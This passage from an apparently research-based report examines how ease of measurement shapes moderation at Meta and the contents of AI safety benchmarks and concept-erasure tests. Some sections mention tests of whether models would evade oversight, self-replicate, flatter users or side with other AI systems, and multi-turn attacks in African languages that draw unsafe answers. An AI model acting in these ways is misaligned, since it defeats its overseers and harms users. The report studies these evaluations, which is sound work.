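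The Board also criticised the use of nudity as a proxy. Facebook said it restricted nudity partly to stop people sharing images of children or of adults who had not consented. Separate rules already covered both, and the Board told the company to enforce those instead of over-enforcing the nudity rule. It accepted that automation might be necessary to remove such images quickly.

Meta responded in July 2021 by improving Instagram's ability to recognise text indicating that an image relates to breast cancer, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so the figure does not measure how many mistakes were avoided. It does suggest that better software can recover some of the missing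 context, though people still have to review the difficult cases.

The Board had also asked Facebook to publish how many automated removals it made under each rule and what proportion it reversed after human review. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a broader figure, *precision*, the share of all removals that were correct. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook. If that rate applied to the 21 million nudity posts of early 2018, about 1.9 million of those decisions would have been mistakes. The nudity detector's precision may be higher or lower, since the 91% is an average across all removals.

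### Catching up on hate speech

The proactive rate for hate speech rose quickly after Zuckerberg's remark. AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled* reports that it rose from 24% at the start of the series to 88.8% in early 2020 and 95% in the following quarter. On Instagram it rose from 44.5% to 84.2% in a single quarter. Facebook credited its detection systems, and hate speech surely did not become much easier to define in those three months.

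By 2020 Facebook had more than 1,000 engineers working on tools to enforce its rules, along with 15,000 content reviewers. Schroepfer said that the need to collect labelled examples had limited how quickly the company could develop detectors, and that it had previously needed to train a separate hate speech model for every language. Newer methods could learn from unlabelled text, and a single model could handle 40 languages. Some of these gains came from general progress in AI rather than from Facebook's work on hate speech.

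Spending money can therefore partly overcome low measurability. The order of events also favours the explanation that concern about a harm leads to better measurement of it. Facebook was already being criticised for its handling of hate speech when its detectors were poor, before they improved.

The company's spending gave it a high proactive rate for hate speech, which means that a program finds most of the posts Facebook acts on under its own rules. People outside the company can still dispute those rules. The detector also needs updating whenever events change what a phrase means, while nudity detectors need less of this maintenance. A company that wants to save money could therefore keep its nudity detector running and let its hate speech detector fall behind.

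### The 2025 policy change

In January 2025 Meta announced it would keep looking proactively for illegal and severe violations but rely more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold at which others removed posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* lists "immigrants are criminals" among the statements Meta now allows.

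Facebook acted on about 5.8 million hate speech posts in the last quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). An Australian royal commission heard in July 2026 that the number had fallen to 1.2 million by the third quarter of 2025, down 79% in less than a year. Social Media Today also reported that proactive detection of hateful conduct fell 7% in the first quarter of 2025.

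The fall followed a deliberate change in policy, so it does not show that hate speech had become harder to detect. Zuckerberg said the company would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg also cited "recent elections" and a cultural shift towards free speech as reasons for the change.

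Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them proactively, according to *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Meta kept looking for this material because of its severity and the law, while relaxing its search for hate speech. A company can pay to make a harm easier to detect and later decide not to look for it.

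Meta and outside researchers disagree about whether users then saw more hate speech. Meta maintained that the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025, and its witness told the royal commission that roughly 0.02% of content was hateful conduct, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. Outside research described in Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* found a steep increase in abuse, though Meta questioned its conclusions.

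Both could be right, because posts that Meta's new rules allow no longer count towards its estimate, and an average across all content can hide a rise in abuse aimed at a small group. Meta does not track which groups hateful conduct targets. The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reported that no major platform could tell the commission from its own data whether antisemitism was rising or falling.

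Meta continued to enforce its rules against nudity. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% in late 2025. Meta credited large language models, which it had used to close gaps in enforcement. Adult nudity is generally legal, so a policy of concentrating on illegal and severe violations does not obviously explain this work. Meta may have pursued it because nudity is easy to detect, or because the company wants to keep the site comfortable for users and advertisers.

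The improvement also looks smaller over a longer period. Facebook's estimate of the prevalence of nudity in early 2018 was 0.07% to 0.09%, almost the same as in 2026, though changes in labelling make them hard to compare. Meta said it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence in the reports after its March 2026 update. If the models that measure nudity miss the same pictures as the models that remove it, the estimate will not include those pictures.

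## Counts of what safety datasets and benchmarks contain

AI safety researchers usually publish their test items, so anyone can count how many concern nudity, hate or manipulation, whereas outsiders cannot inspect the posts behind the totals in Facebook's reports. Several teams have counted AI safety test items this way since 2025. Their results depend heavily on whether they counted prompts, datasets or papers, and one very large collection can determine the result.

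### Eight collections of image prompts

Bavalatti and colleagues pooled the prompts (written requests for pictures) from their eight datasets and used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them into 18 classes. Sixteen classes came from an existing list of AI risks, one was for harmless prompts, and one was for harms that fitted nowhere else.

Sexual content made up about 49% of the prompts, and no other harm exceeded 7.72%. About a quarter of the prompts were benign, meaning they did not explicitly ask for a harmful picture. Only 91 prompts concerned manipulation.

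The team then read 1,316 prompts to estimate how often the language model had chosen the right class. These are some of the results:

| Class | Prompts in the pooled data | Prompts checked | Estimated accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 56,227 | 491 | 96% (94–97%) |
| Criminal activities | no total given | 30 | 91% (79–98%) |
| Violence and extremism | 3,790 | 33 | 77% (62–89%) |
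| Hate and toxicity | 8,660 | 77 | 75% (65–84%) |
| Manipulation | 91 | 30 | 72% (55–86%) |
| Fundamental rights | no total given | 30 | 39% (24–56%) |

Sexual content is the largest class and the one the model labelled most accurately, as the measurability claim predicts. The other rows fit the claim badly. The model labelled manipulation about as accurately as hate, yet prompts about hate outnumbered those about manipulation 95 to 1. It also did very well on criminal activities, which the review lists among the neglected subjects.

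The figures for the rarer classes are rough because the team checked only about 30 prompts for each. They also measure how easily a program can sort written requests. A program may easily recognise a request for a misleading advertisement even if people disagree about whether the finished picture manipulates viewers.

The sorting may have inflated the share of sexual content, because each prompt went into only one class even though the team found that many belonged in several. Most of the prompts that their writers had labeled as discrimination or bias ended up under sexual content. A request for a degrading sexual picture of someone from a minority would therefore probably count only as sexual.

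A finer classification put 9,222 prompts under "non-consensual nudity", more than the whole of hate and toxicity. This count is weak evidence that consent is one of the best-covered subjects in image safety, because the team did not check the finer labels by hand. Most of the sexual prompts are captions of explicit pictures, which would rarely indicate to the model whether the person shown had agreed to anything.

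### How much one dataset contributes

Those captions come from SafeGenExplicit56k, which supplies 55,993 of the 119,561 prompts. Its makers ran captioning programs over explicit images and kept the caption that best matched each one. The next largest dataset, CoPro, has 46,072 prompts on a mixture of harms, and the other six have between 200 and 6,571 each.

To see how far the 49% depends on SafeGenExplicit56k, one can subtract it. The review does not give the number of sexual prompts in each dataset, but it reports that fewer than 10% of the prompts in this one are benign. Since they all describe explicit images, it seems reasonable to assume that between 90% and 100% are sexual. The calculation from the rounded figures is:

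- Sexual prompts in all eight datasets: 0.49 × 119,561 ≈ 58,600
- Prompts in the other seven datasets: 119,561 − 55,993 = 63,568
- Sexual share of the other seven, if all of SafeGenExplicit56k is sexual: (58,600 − 55,993) / 63,568 ≈ 4%
- Sexual share of the other seven, if 90% of it is sexual: (58,600 − 50,400) / 63,568 ≈ 13%

The review also has exact counts for four kinds of sexual content, which add up to 56,227. That is only 47% of 119,561. It is 49% of 114,841, the total in the review's table of languages, so the team probably calculated its percentages from the smaller number. The review does not explain what happened to the other 4,720 prompts, and the answer affects the result:

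| Figures used | If all of SafeGenExplicit56k is sexual | If 90% of it is sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures | 4% | 13% |
| Exact counts, with the missing prompts taken from the other seven datasets | 0.4% | 10% |
| Exact counts, with the missing prompts taken from SafeGenExplicit56k | 8% | 16% |

The 0.4% figure is almost certainly too low, because it would leave only 234 sexual prompts in the other seven datasets. Two of those datasets, MMA Diffusion and SneakyPrompt, together contain 1,012 prompts and focus on "not safe for work" requests. But even the highest estimate is about a third of the headline figure.

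Outside SafeGenExplicit56k, hate may well be the most common harm. If nearly all of the 8,660 prompts on hate and toxicity come from the other seven datasets, they make up about 14% of the prompts in those datasets. This total is also uncertain, because the three subcategories the review lists under hate add up to only 5,804. Sexual content and hate could therefore be about equally common there.

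Counting datasets instead of prompts still shows an emphasis on sexual content, but a weaker one, at three of eight datasets compared with half of all prompts. The review names SafeGenExplicit56k, MMA Diffusion and SneakyPrompt as the three datasets with the least balanced mixture of harms, and all three concentrate on sexual or "not safe for work" material. None of the other five specialises in a different harm, so sexual content appears to be the only harm for which researchers in this sample built separate datasets.

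Prompt counts also exaggerate the work involved. Bavalatti and colleagues measured how much the prompts in each class differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means that two prompts match and 1 means that they are unrelated. Sexual prompts had the lowest average, 0.60, compared with 0.86 for hate. The nonsense word "araffe", apparently a captioning program's mistake, occurs almost 3,000 times in SafeGenExplicit56k. A researcher who wrote 500 varied prompts about manipulation by hand might have worked harder and tested more, but would have barely changed the percentages.

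The way SafeGenExplicit56k was built gives the measurability claim some support. Explicit images were available in bulk, and a program could caption them without anyone having to decide what made each one harmful. There is no obvious equivalent for manipulative images. However, for CoPro, a language model wrote prompts from a list of unsafe concepts, including violence and hate. That method works for any harm someone can name, so nudity may already have lost much of its advantage as a subject for large prompt collections.

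### How 210 benchmarks keep score

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well their makers understood the danger beforehand, rather than by subject as in the eight-dataset review. Of these, 170 test only predefined dangers. Another 33 look for new ways of producing an already anticipated danger, for example by having a program keep altering a prompt until the model produces a harmful response. Five cover problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two look for dangers that nobody foresaw.

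The scoring is just as uniform, since 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates, usually without estimating uncertainty. On a pass-or-fail test, a chatbot that swears in five answers out of 100 gets the same score as one that gives working instructions for making a poison in five out of 100. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 14 cite earlier research, industry standards or usage policies to justify their levels. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

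These figures are good evidence that benchmark makers prefer tests that are easy to score, but little evidence of which harms get neglected, because a researcher can write a pass-or-fail question about almost anything. When a harm is hard to measure, benchmark makers may substitute a question that has a definite answer rather than leave the harm out.

### The missing questions on loss of control

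The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". An accompanying Code of Practice lists capabilities and tendencies developers should consider, from discriminatory bias to evading human oversight. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to this list. They first tested the model on 597 expert-labelled questions, and it agreed well with the experts.

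On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, 31.2% tested whether its performance was reliable, and 17.2% tested for bias. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

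Most of the questions had little to do with safety. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the total. The matching process treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so hallucination has the most questions mainly because general knowledge tests are so large. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of about 106,700 hallucination questions, while TruthfulQA, the only one of the six designed to draw out falsehoods, accounts for 738.

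The same problem affects the zero counts. Nobody would expect a collection of academic exams to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so the absence of such questions does not show that nobody tests for it. The selection of six benchmarks also left out some relevant tests, including SecureBio, which Prandi and colleagues list among the benchmarks that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. The total of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons therefore understates what those companies test.

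For manipulation, the method overcounts instead. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions relate to "harmful manipulation", because they count hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly concern a model's capacity to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A regulator who read only the summary table might conclude that manipulation was the best-tested risk.

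Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 19 public benchmarks for *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, choosing those they thought gave the clearest evidence on the Code's four main systemic risks. Their dashboard displays these in 20 rows: 11 on manipulation, five on cyberattacks, three on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one on loss of control.

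The single test for loss of control consists of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against the people running it. It dates from 2023, so it was already public when Prandi and colleagues published their counts of zero. But asking a model whether it would evade oversight is very different from observing whether it does. Neither count includes the tests by developers and outside evaluators that never become public benchmarks.

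Judging by their descriptions, none of the tests in the 11 rows on manipulation measures whether anybody's beliefs or behaviour changed. One has a model name a country's role models and marks it down if too many come from autocratic regimes. Another attributes a famous quotation to the wrong person and checks whether the model objects. Two come closer to the subject. PersuSafety has a model act as a persuader for an unethical purpose, and DarkBench tests for flattery and for attempts to keep the user talking. A simple version of the measurability claim predicts few tests for a harm that is so hard to detect. Having 11 rows fits poorly with that prediction, but their contents reduce the conflict.

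These substitutes are fairly easy to score. Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade a sample of responses, and they agreed about as well on manipulation as on cyberattacks. But when a program reworded the items or placed them in a new scenario, a human judge thought that 67% of the manipulation items still tested the same harm, compared with 92% for cyberattacks. The samples had only 24 pairs for each risk, but they suggest that the score for manipulation depends more on the exact wording of the question.

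### Which harms lead in text

Nudity has no comparable lead in tests of language models. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave five text benchmarks equal weight so that one huge dataset would not dominate. They grouped the prompts by meaning and asked a language model to name the groups. The most distinct groups concerned hate, self-harm, weapons, private information and criminal planning, and none was called sexual content. Sexual prompts may still be scattered through the groups, because the model named each group after seeing only a few examples.

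Bias is another leading subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. It lists eight entries under bias, more than under any other safety concept. In Prandi and colleagues' corpus, bias has the second-highest number of questions, but 96.4% of them come from one benchmark, BBQ. BBQ therefore distorts the figures for text, much as SafeGenExplicit56k does for images.

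BBQ tests for bias with multiple-choice questions, so a program can score it. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly.

Desai and colleagues found evidence that poor reasoning affects BBQ scores a good deal. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. If BBQ measured bias, models that did well on it should also do well on those other bias tests. The finding matters for what companies report, because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

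The problem extends beyond BBQ. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently, while tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agree. How tests were scored predicted their agreement better than their subject did. When Desai and colleagues separated tests graded by a language model from the rest, sharing a subject no longer predicted any extra agreement. They caution that a concept such as bias may consist of several different things, in which case weak agreement would not mean the tests are bad.

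Bias is therefore harder to measure than one would guess from the number of tests. An answer key lets people agree on a model's score without agreeing on whether the model is biased. Two people looking at a picture of a naked body would usually agree on what it shows, even if they disagreed about whether it did any harm. Ease of scoring may explain why both subjects are popular, but the designers of bias tests had to create that ease by supplying an answer key.

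### Papers and languages

A count of papers supports the measurability claim more directly. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 372 studies, dated January 2022 to May 2025, of language models and harmful content. Most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which the survey describes as "easier to label and benchmark". Fewer dealt with online harassment, although it is common.

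Zhang and colleagues found little work on harassment, even though their search terms included "harassment", "cyberbullying", "trolling" and "online abuse". Harassment is plausibly harder to label because it depends on who the target is and what the sender intends, while a slur is visible in a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also did not search for nudity, self-harm or election falsehoods, so their survey cannot show how those subjects compare.

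English accounted for 98.4% of the image prompts whose language Bavalatti and colleagues identified. Swahili came second with 636 prompts, compared with 267 for French. Some of the prompts counted as Swahili may not be Swahili, since several datasets contain gibberish that the language-identification program could have mislabeled.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined what 20 multilingual text datasets actually contain in Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, for a total of 25 parts. A dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by a single person. One project used the same steps for Hausa and Swahili, but only the Swahili translations met its quality threshold.

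Hausa and Swahili both have hate speech datasets reviewed by native speakers, but neither has any native-language material on sexual content or self-harm. Onuoha and colleagues point out that a general shortage of resources alone would not predict a complete gap in these two subjects.

Safety researchers in some places therefore test for other harms before sexual content. One explanation is that an image detector works whatever language people speak, while a test of sexual text needs someone to write or collect examples in each language. On that view, sexual content loses its priority where it is no longer easier to test for than other harms. But much of the African work came from researchers who set out to study hate speech, so the difference may equally reflect what they considered urgent.

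### What counts can establish about cause

User demand or a taboo about nudity could produce the same totals as ease of measurement. A total from a single date cannot distinguish between these explanations, and none of the counts covers the same subjects year after year, which would show whether work increased after a good detector appeared.

The methods of counting also favour harms that are easy to measure. Desai and colleagues excluded any benchmark that needed human scoring or more than one exchange with the model, because they wanted to automate their experiment and limit its cost. Such benchmarks would suit slow manipulation or emotional dependence. These harms can therefore be missing from a count both because few people build tests for them and because reviewers exclude the tests that do exist.

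A more useful comparison would hold the harm constant and vary only how easy it is to test, and Onuoha and colleagues describe something close to this. In an earlier study, Swahili prompts drew unsafe answers from an older model in about 83% of attempts. When other researchers repeated the work in 2026, developers had largely fixed the problem for single prompts, but attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful answers roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language.

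Both kinds of attack seek the same forbidden material, but a single translated prompt is much easier to test than a conversation. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that developers fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark and left the other largely unfixed. This is some of the best evidence for the measurability claim in these studies, though single prompts may also have been easier to fix, or developers may have known about them for longer. Comparing records of when each company began work on each attack with the dates when easy tests for it appeared would help to decide between these explanations.

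## Experiments with nudity detectors and their alternatives

*Concept erasure* means altering an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, guns or a particular painter's style. Researchers who propose a new method have to show that it works better than the old ones, and many use the same test for nudity. The test's prompts, generator and detector are all public, so anyone can check in detail what the score measures.

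### How the standard test works

The test starts with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 text prompts for generating images that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues released in 2022 with an early safety method called Safe Latent Diffusion. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that real users wrote the prompts and that they are unusually likely to produce seven kinds of harmful image. Sexual content is only one of these, along with hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking material and illegal activity.

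A researcher sends every prompt to an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. NudeNet, an open-source detector from 2019, then searches each picture for exposed body parts and assigns each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researcher counts the detections above a chosen threshold and repeats the process with the altered generator. A lower total is better. The total counts body parts rather than pictures, so one picture can add several detections.

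Schramowski and colleagues originally scored all seven harms, using NudeNet and a broader detector called Q16. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues used counts of exposed body parts to demonstrate an erasure method called ESD, and many later researchers also used such counts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran the 4,703 prompts through NudeNet again. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) switched to newer generators and different prompts but kept NudeNet for scoring, "following previous works".

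Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, set the threshold at 0.6 and compared two versions of their own method with 16 earlier results. The standard version steers the generator away from descriptions of unsafe content and towards descriptions of safe content. The strict version only steers it away from the unsafe ones. The unaltered generator produced 646 detections, and the strict version cut them to 15. Some of their results appear below, with the body parts sorted into two groups:

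| Generator | Breasts (female and male), genitals and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 304 | 342 | 646 |
| ESD-u (2023) | 33 | 88 | 121 |
| MACE (2024) | 34 | 75 | 109 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, standard | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| AdvUnlearn (2024) | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| SAeUron (2025) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, strict | 3 | 12 | 15 |

### What the total counts

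Feet, bellies and armpits make up more than half of the original 646 detections and 12 of the last 15. Few people would call a picture unsafe because it shows an armpit. A visible belly may mean that someone is wearing very little, but it may also mean that the person is at the beach, and bare feet are even weaker evidence of nudity.

Without these three parts, AdvUnlearn moves from third place to first, and SAeUron falls from second to fourth. The leading methods differ by only a few detections among 4,703 pictures, so chance could easily explain their order. The drop from 304 to 3 is too large for chance to explain easily. The test therefore gives good evidence that a method removes most nudity, but it doesn't reliably rank the leading methods.

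Chen and colleagues tested the same unaltered generator on the same prompts and got 1,234 detections, nearly twice as many as Kumar and colleagues. The most common were female breasts (391) and armpits (330). Feet, bellies and armpits together made up 54% of the total, almost the same share as in Kumar and colleagues' table. Both teams also used the same image size, number of drawing steps and guidance strength (how closely the picture must follow the prompt).

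A different threshold is a likely reason for the gap, since published thresholds range from 0.45 to 0.8. Suppose NudeNet finds five body parts in a set of pictures, with confidences of 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.90. The same pictures would score 5 at a threshold of 0.45, 3 at 0.6 and 1 at 0.8.

A different threshold would normally raise or lower every method's count together, but the two tables give opposite results on whether Ablating Concepts, an erasure method from 2023, reduces nudity. Kumar and colleagues report 838 detections for it, more than for the unaltered generator, while Chen and colleagues report 291, less than a quarter of the unaltered total. Chen and colleagues trained it with unusually aggressive settings for nudity, which may explain the difference.

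### When detectors disagree

NudeNet detects body parts, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model (a program that takes in both images and text), assesses the whole image against a written policy. In a 2026 comparison on the same set of images, NudeNet flagged 67.9% and LlavaGuard rated 11.5% unsafe. At least 56.4% of the images were therefore flagged by NudeNet but not by LlavaGuard.

NudeNet detects listed body parts and LlavaGuard applies a written policy, so a large gap between their results is not surprising. NudeNet can flag a swimmer, a classical statue or a breastfeeding mother, but a written policy can allow all three and forbid only sexual display. The gap does not show that LlavaGuard was right, because a lenient policy would also allow pictures that many people consider harmful.

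Q16 is broader than NudeNet. Its name comes from the sixteenth question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend or disturb people. The program gives a single verdict, inappropriate or not, without naming the harm. Kumar and colleagues used it to check all seven kinds of I2P prompt, and the results contradict their nudity count:

| Test | Unaltered generator | Standard version | Strict version |
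|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Q16, all seven harms | 48.9% | 18.1% | 33.4% |
| Q16, sexual prompts | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Q16, violent prompts | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Q16, harassment prompts | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Q16, illegal activity prompts | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |

The strict version had the best nudity score, but Q16 flagged its pictures more often than the standard version's for every harm, including sexual content. It did no better than the unaltered generator on harassment and illegal activity. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to an overly restrictive reward during training. In their abstract, they present the 15 detections and the 18.07% together as results of "our method", though no single version achieved both.

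The standard version's results also bear on whether work on nudity diverts attention from other harms. Kumar and colleagues trained it on more than 1,900 unsafe prompts, all aimed at nudity, along with thousands of ordinary ones. Yet Q16 also flagged far fewer of its pictures for violence and self-harm. If Q16's flags are accurate, the work on nudity helped with the other harms, as happens in the multitask model when two tasks make each other easier. But there are reasons to doubt both detectors when a generator's pictures have deteriorated.

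### Why ruined pictures score well

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, define the goal of concept erasure mathematically. They write φ(y) = 1 if a picture y shows the unwanted concept and φ(y) = 0 if it does not. For a generator M and prompts p, the *concept risk* is the average value of φ over the pictures that M produces:

risk = E[φ(M(p))]

A good method must achieve a low risk on prompts that used to produce the concept and leave the generator's behaviour on unrelated prompts unchanged. A generator that produced grey static for every prompt would have a risk of zero but fail the second requirement. The NudeNet total roughly reflects the first requirement and does not measure the second.

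This definition assumes that φ exists. NudeNet approximates φ for nudity, but people would have to agree on which pictures are manipulative before anyone could build a φ for manipulation. The mathematics applies equally well to both harms, but researchers can only run the experiment on a harm if someone can supply φ.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, report that NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. They replaced both with a vision-language model that sorts pictures into four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means roughly that the picture no longer contains a recognisable person.

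On one set of 79 prompts, an earlier method called RECE produced no full violations, but 36 of its pictures (45.6%) were irrelevant. Kil and colleagues' method produced two full violations and one irrelevant picture. RECE would rank first if only full violations were counted.

Kil and colleagues designed both the scoring scheme and the method that scores best under it, so the scheme may favour their method. Their main safety rate is also lenient because it counts partial violations as successes. But a picture without a recognisable person still seems a poor answer to a request for a portrait.

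Researchers usually check picture quality separately, using ordinary prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which statistically compares two sets of images; lower is better. This check can miss damage that appears only on sensitive prompts. In Kil and colleagues' results, RECE had a slightly better FID on COCO than UCE, the method it builds on, yet UCE had ruined only 3.8% of the pictures in the 79-prompt test.

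Kumar and colleagues encountered a related problem in a trial that only penalised the generator for matching unsafe prompts. NudeNet's average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but image quality worsened, with the FID rising from 91 to 167. Their final reward brought the unsafe score down to 0.002 with an FID of 99. A very low nudity score therefore does not show whether the generator still produces good images.

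Removing concepts other than nudity can cause the same kind of damage. Li and colleagues tested several methods for removing guns, then checked whether the generators could still draw cameras, phones and umbrellas. Co-Erasing removed guns completely in the basic test, but it lowered the preservation score for cameras from the unaltered generator's 92.5% to 39.7%. Li and colleagues' own method kept the score at 92.1%.

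The paper describes nudity as "sensitive and safety-critical content" but classes guns as objects, along with churches and tench, a kind of fish. Guns are as easy to detect as nudity, so ease of detection does not explain why the paper treats nudity, but not guns, as a safety test. Moral convention, user demand or the habit of copying earlier papers could explain it.

### Other harms in 2023

A 2023 competition shows how much worse detectors were then at finding other harms. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) invited the public to find innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures between July and October, and five trained raters judged each pair.

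Quaye and colleagues then ran the pictures through a set of seven private detectors, each trained to find particular harms. They counted a picture as caught if any detector put the probability of harm above 50%. The table compares the detectors' results with the raters' agreement:

| Harm | Pictures in which at least one rater saw it | Share of those in which a majority saw it | Pictures in the detector test | Unsafe pictures caught |
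|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 828 | 93% | 805 | 99.5% |
| Violence | 386 | 55% | 259 | 58.8% |
| Hate | 119 | 3% | 12 | 30.0% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 150 | 2% | 21 | 23.5% |

At least two raters saw the harm in every picture in the detector test. The last column covers only the pictures that most raters also called unsafe. For bias, that leaves 17 pictures, of which the detectors caught four. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly lie between 10% and 47%. The samples for sexual content and violence are much larger, and the difference between their detection rates is far too big to be due to chance.

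Detectors did best on the harm that people agreed about most, as the measurability claim would predict. Participants submitted 407 pictures as examples of stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters confirmed only three. This disagreement has more than one possible cause. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people judge bias according to their own background and experience, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants. The raters may have missed some bias that was obvious to the people it concerned.

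The detectors' makers may also never have tried to detect bias. Quaye and colleagues mention detectors for hate speech and violence but do not list all seven. If none was for stereotypes, the low figure is partly a result of what the makers chose to build. The effect of such choices is clearer in Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which concentrates on sexual content and flagged only 40% of the pictures that people considered unsafe. Poor detection of a harm can therefore result from neglect of that harm, and can also lead to further neglect.

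### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

Vision-language models can answer a question about almost any harm without a separate detector for each. To find out how far their judge could be trusted, Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to sort 400 pictures into the same four groups that the model used. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model. The published comparison covers 328 pictures:

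| Harm | Pictures | Agreement between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 43 | 93.0% |
| Violence | 40 | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 43 | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 39 | 82.1% |
| Disturbing content | 39 | 82.1% |
| Hate | 42 | 78.6% |
| Shocking content | 42 | 76.2% |
| Harassment | 40 | 70.0% |

The gap between sexual content and violence was 41 percentage points in the 2023 data and only three here. The two figures measure different things, since Quaye and colleagues counted the unsafe pictures that detectors caught, while Kil and colleagues measured how often a model and people chose the same label out of four. Even so, a drop this large probably means programs have become much better at judging violence relative to nudity.

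The judge still lagged by 14 points on hate and 23 on harassment. The samples are small, so plausible values range from roughly 81% to 98% for sexual content and from 55% to 82% for harassment. The test covered eight harms but not stereotypes and bias, on which the 2023 detectors did worst, so it cannot show whether that gap has narrowed.

If measurability drives research, work on removing violence should now increase, because researchers can score violence almost as reliably as nudity. In a small example of this, Kil and colleagues used their judge to test erasure on all seven I2P harms. However, they still used an older detector, Q16, to choose the prompts. They tested the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity for each harm, so they may have left out prompts whose harm Q16 tends to overlook.

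Their results also show that a harm can be easy to judge and still hard to remove. With their method, 98.3% of the pictures from sexual prompts counted as safe, compared with 88.3% for violence and 46.7% for illegal activity. Yet the judge's labels matched people's almost as often for illegal activity as for violence. Better detection alone may therefore not bring equal progress on every harm.

Choi and Yoon's work shows how the lack of a detector can delay research on a harm. Their method uses a detector's score to steer the generator during image generation, so it can only remove harms that a detector can recognise. For nudity, they used an existing open-source detector. For violence, they found that "no comparable open-source detector is available" and had to train their own using I2P, treating its violence, self-harm and shocking categories as unsafe and the other four as safe.

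They then tested the method on two fast generators, with 79 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. NudeNet scored the nudity and Q16 the violence:

| Generator | Nudity flagged, before and after | Violence flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
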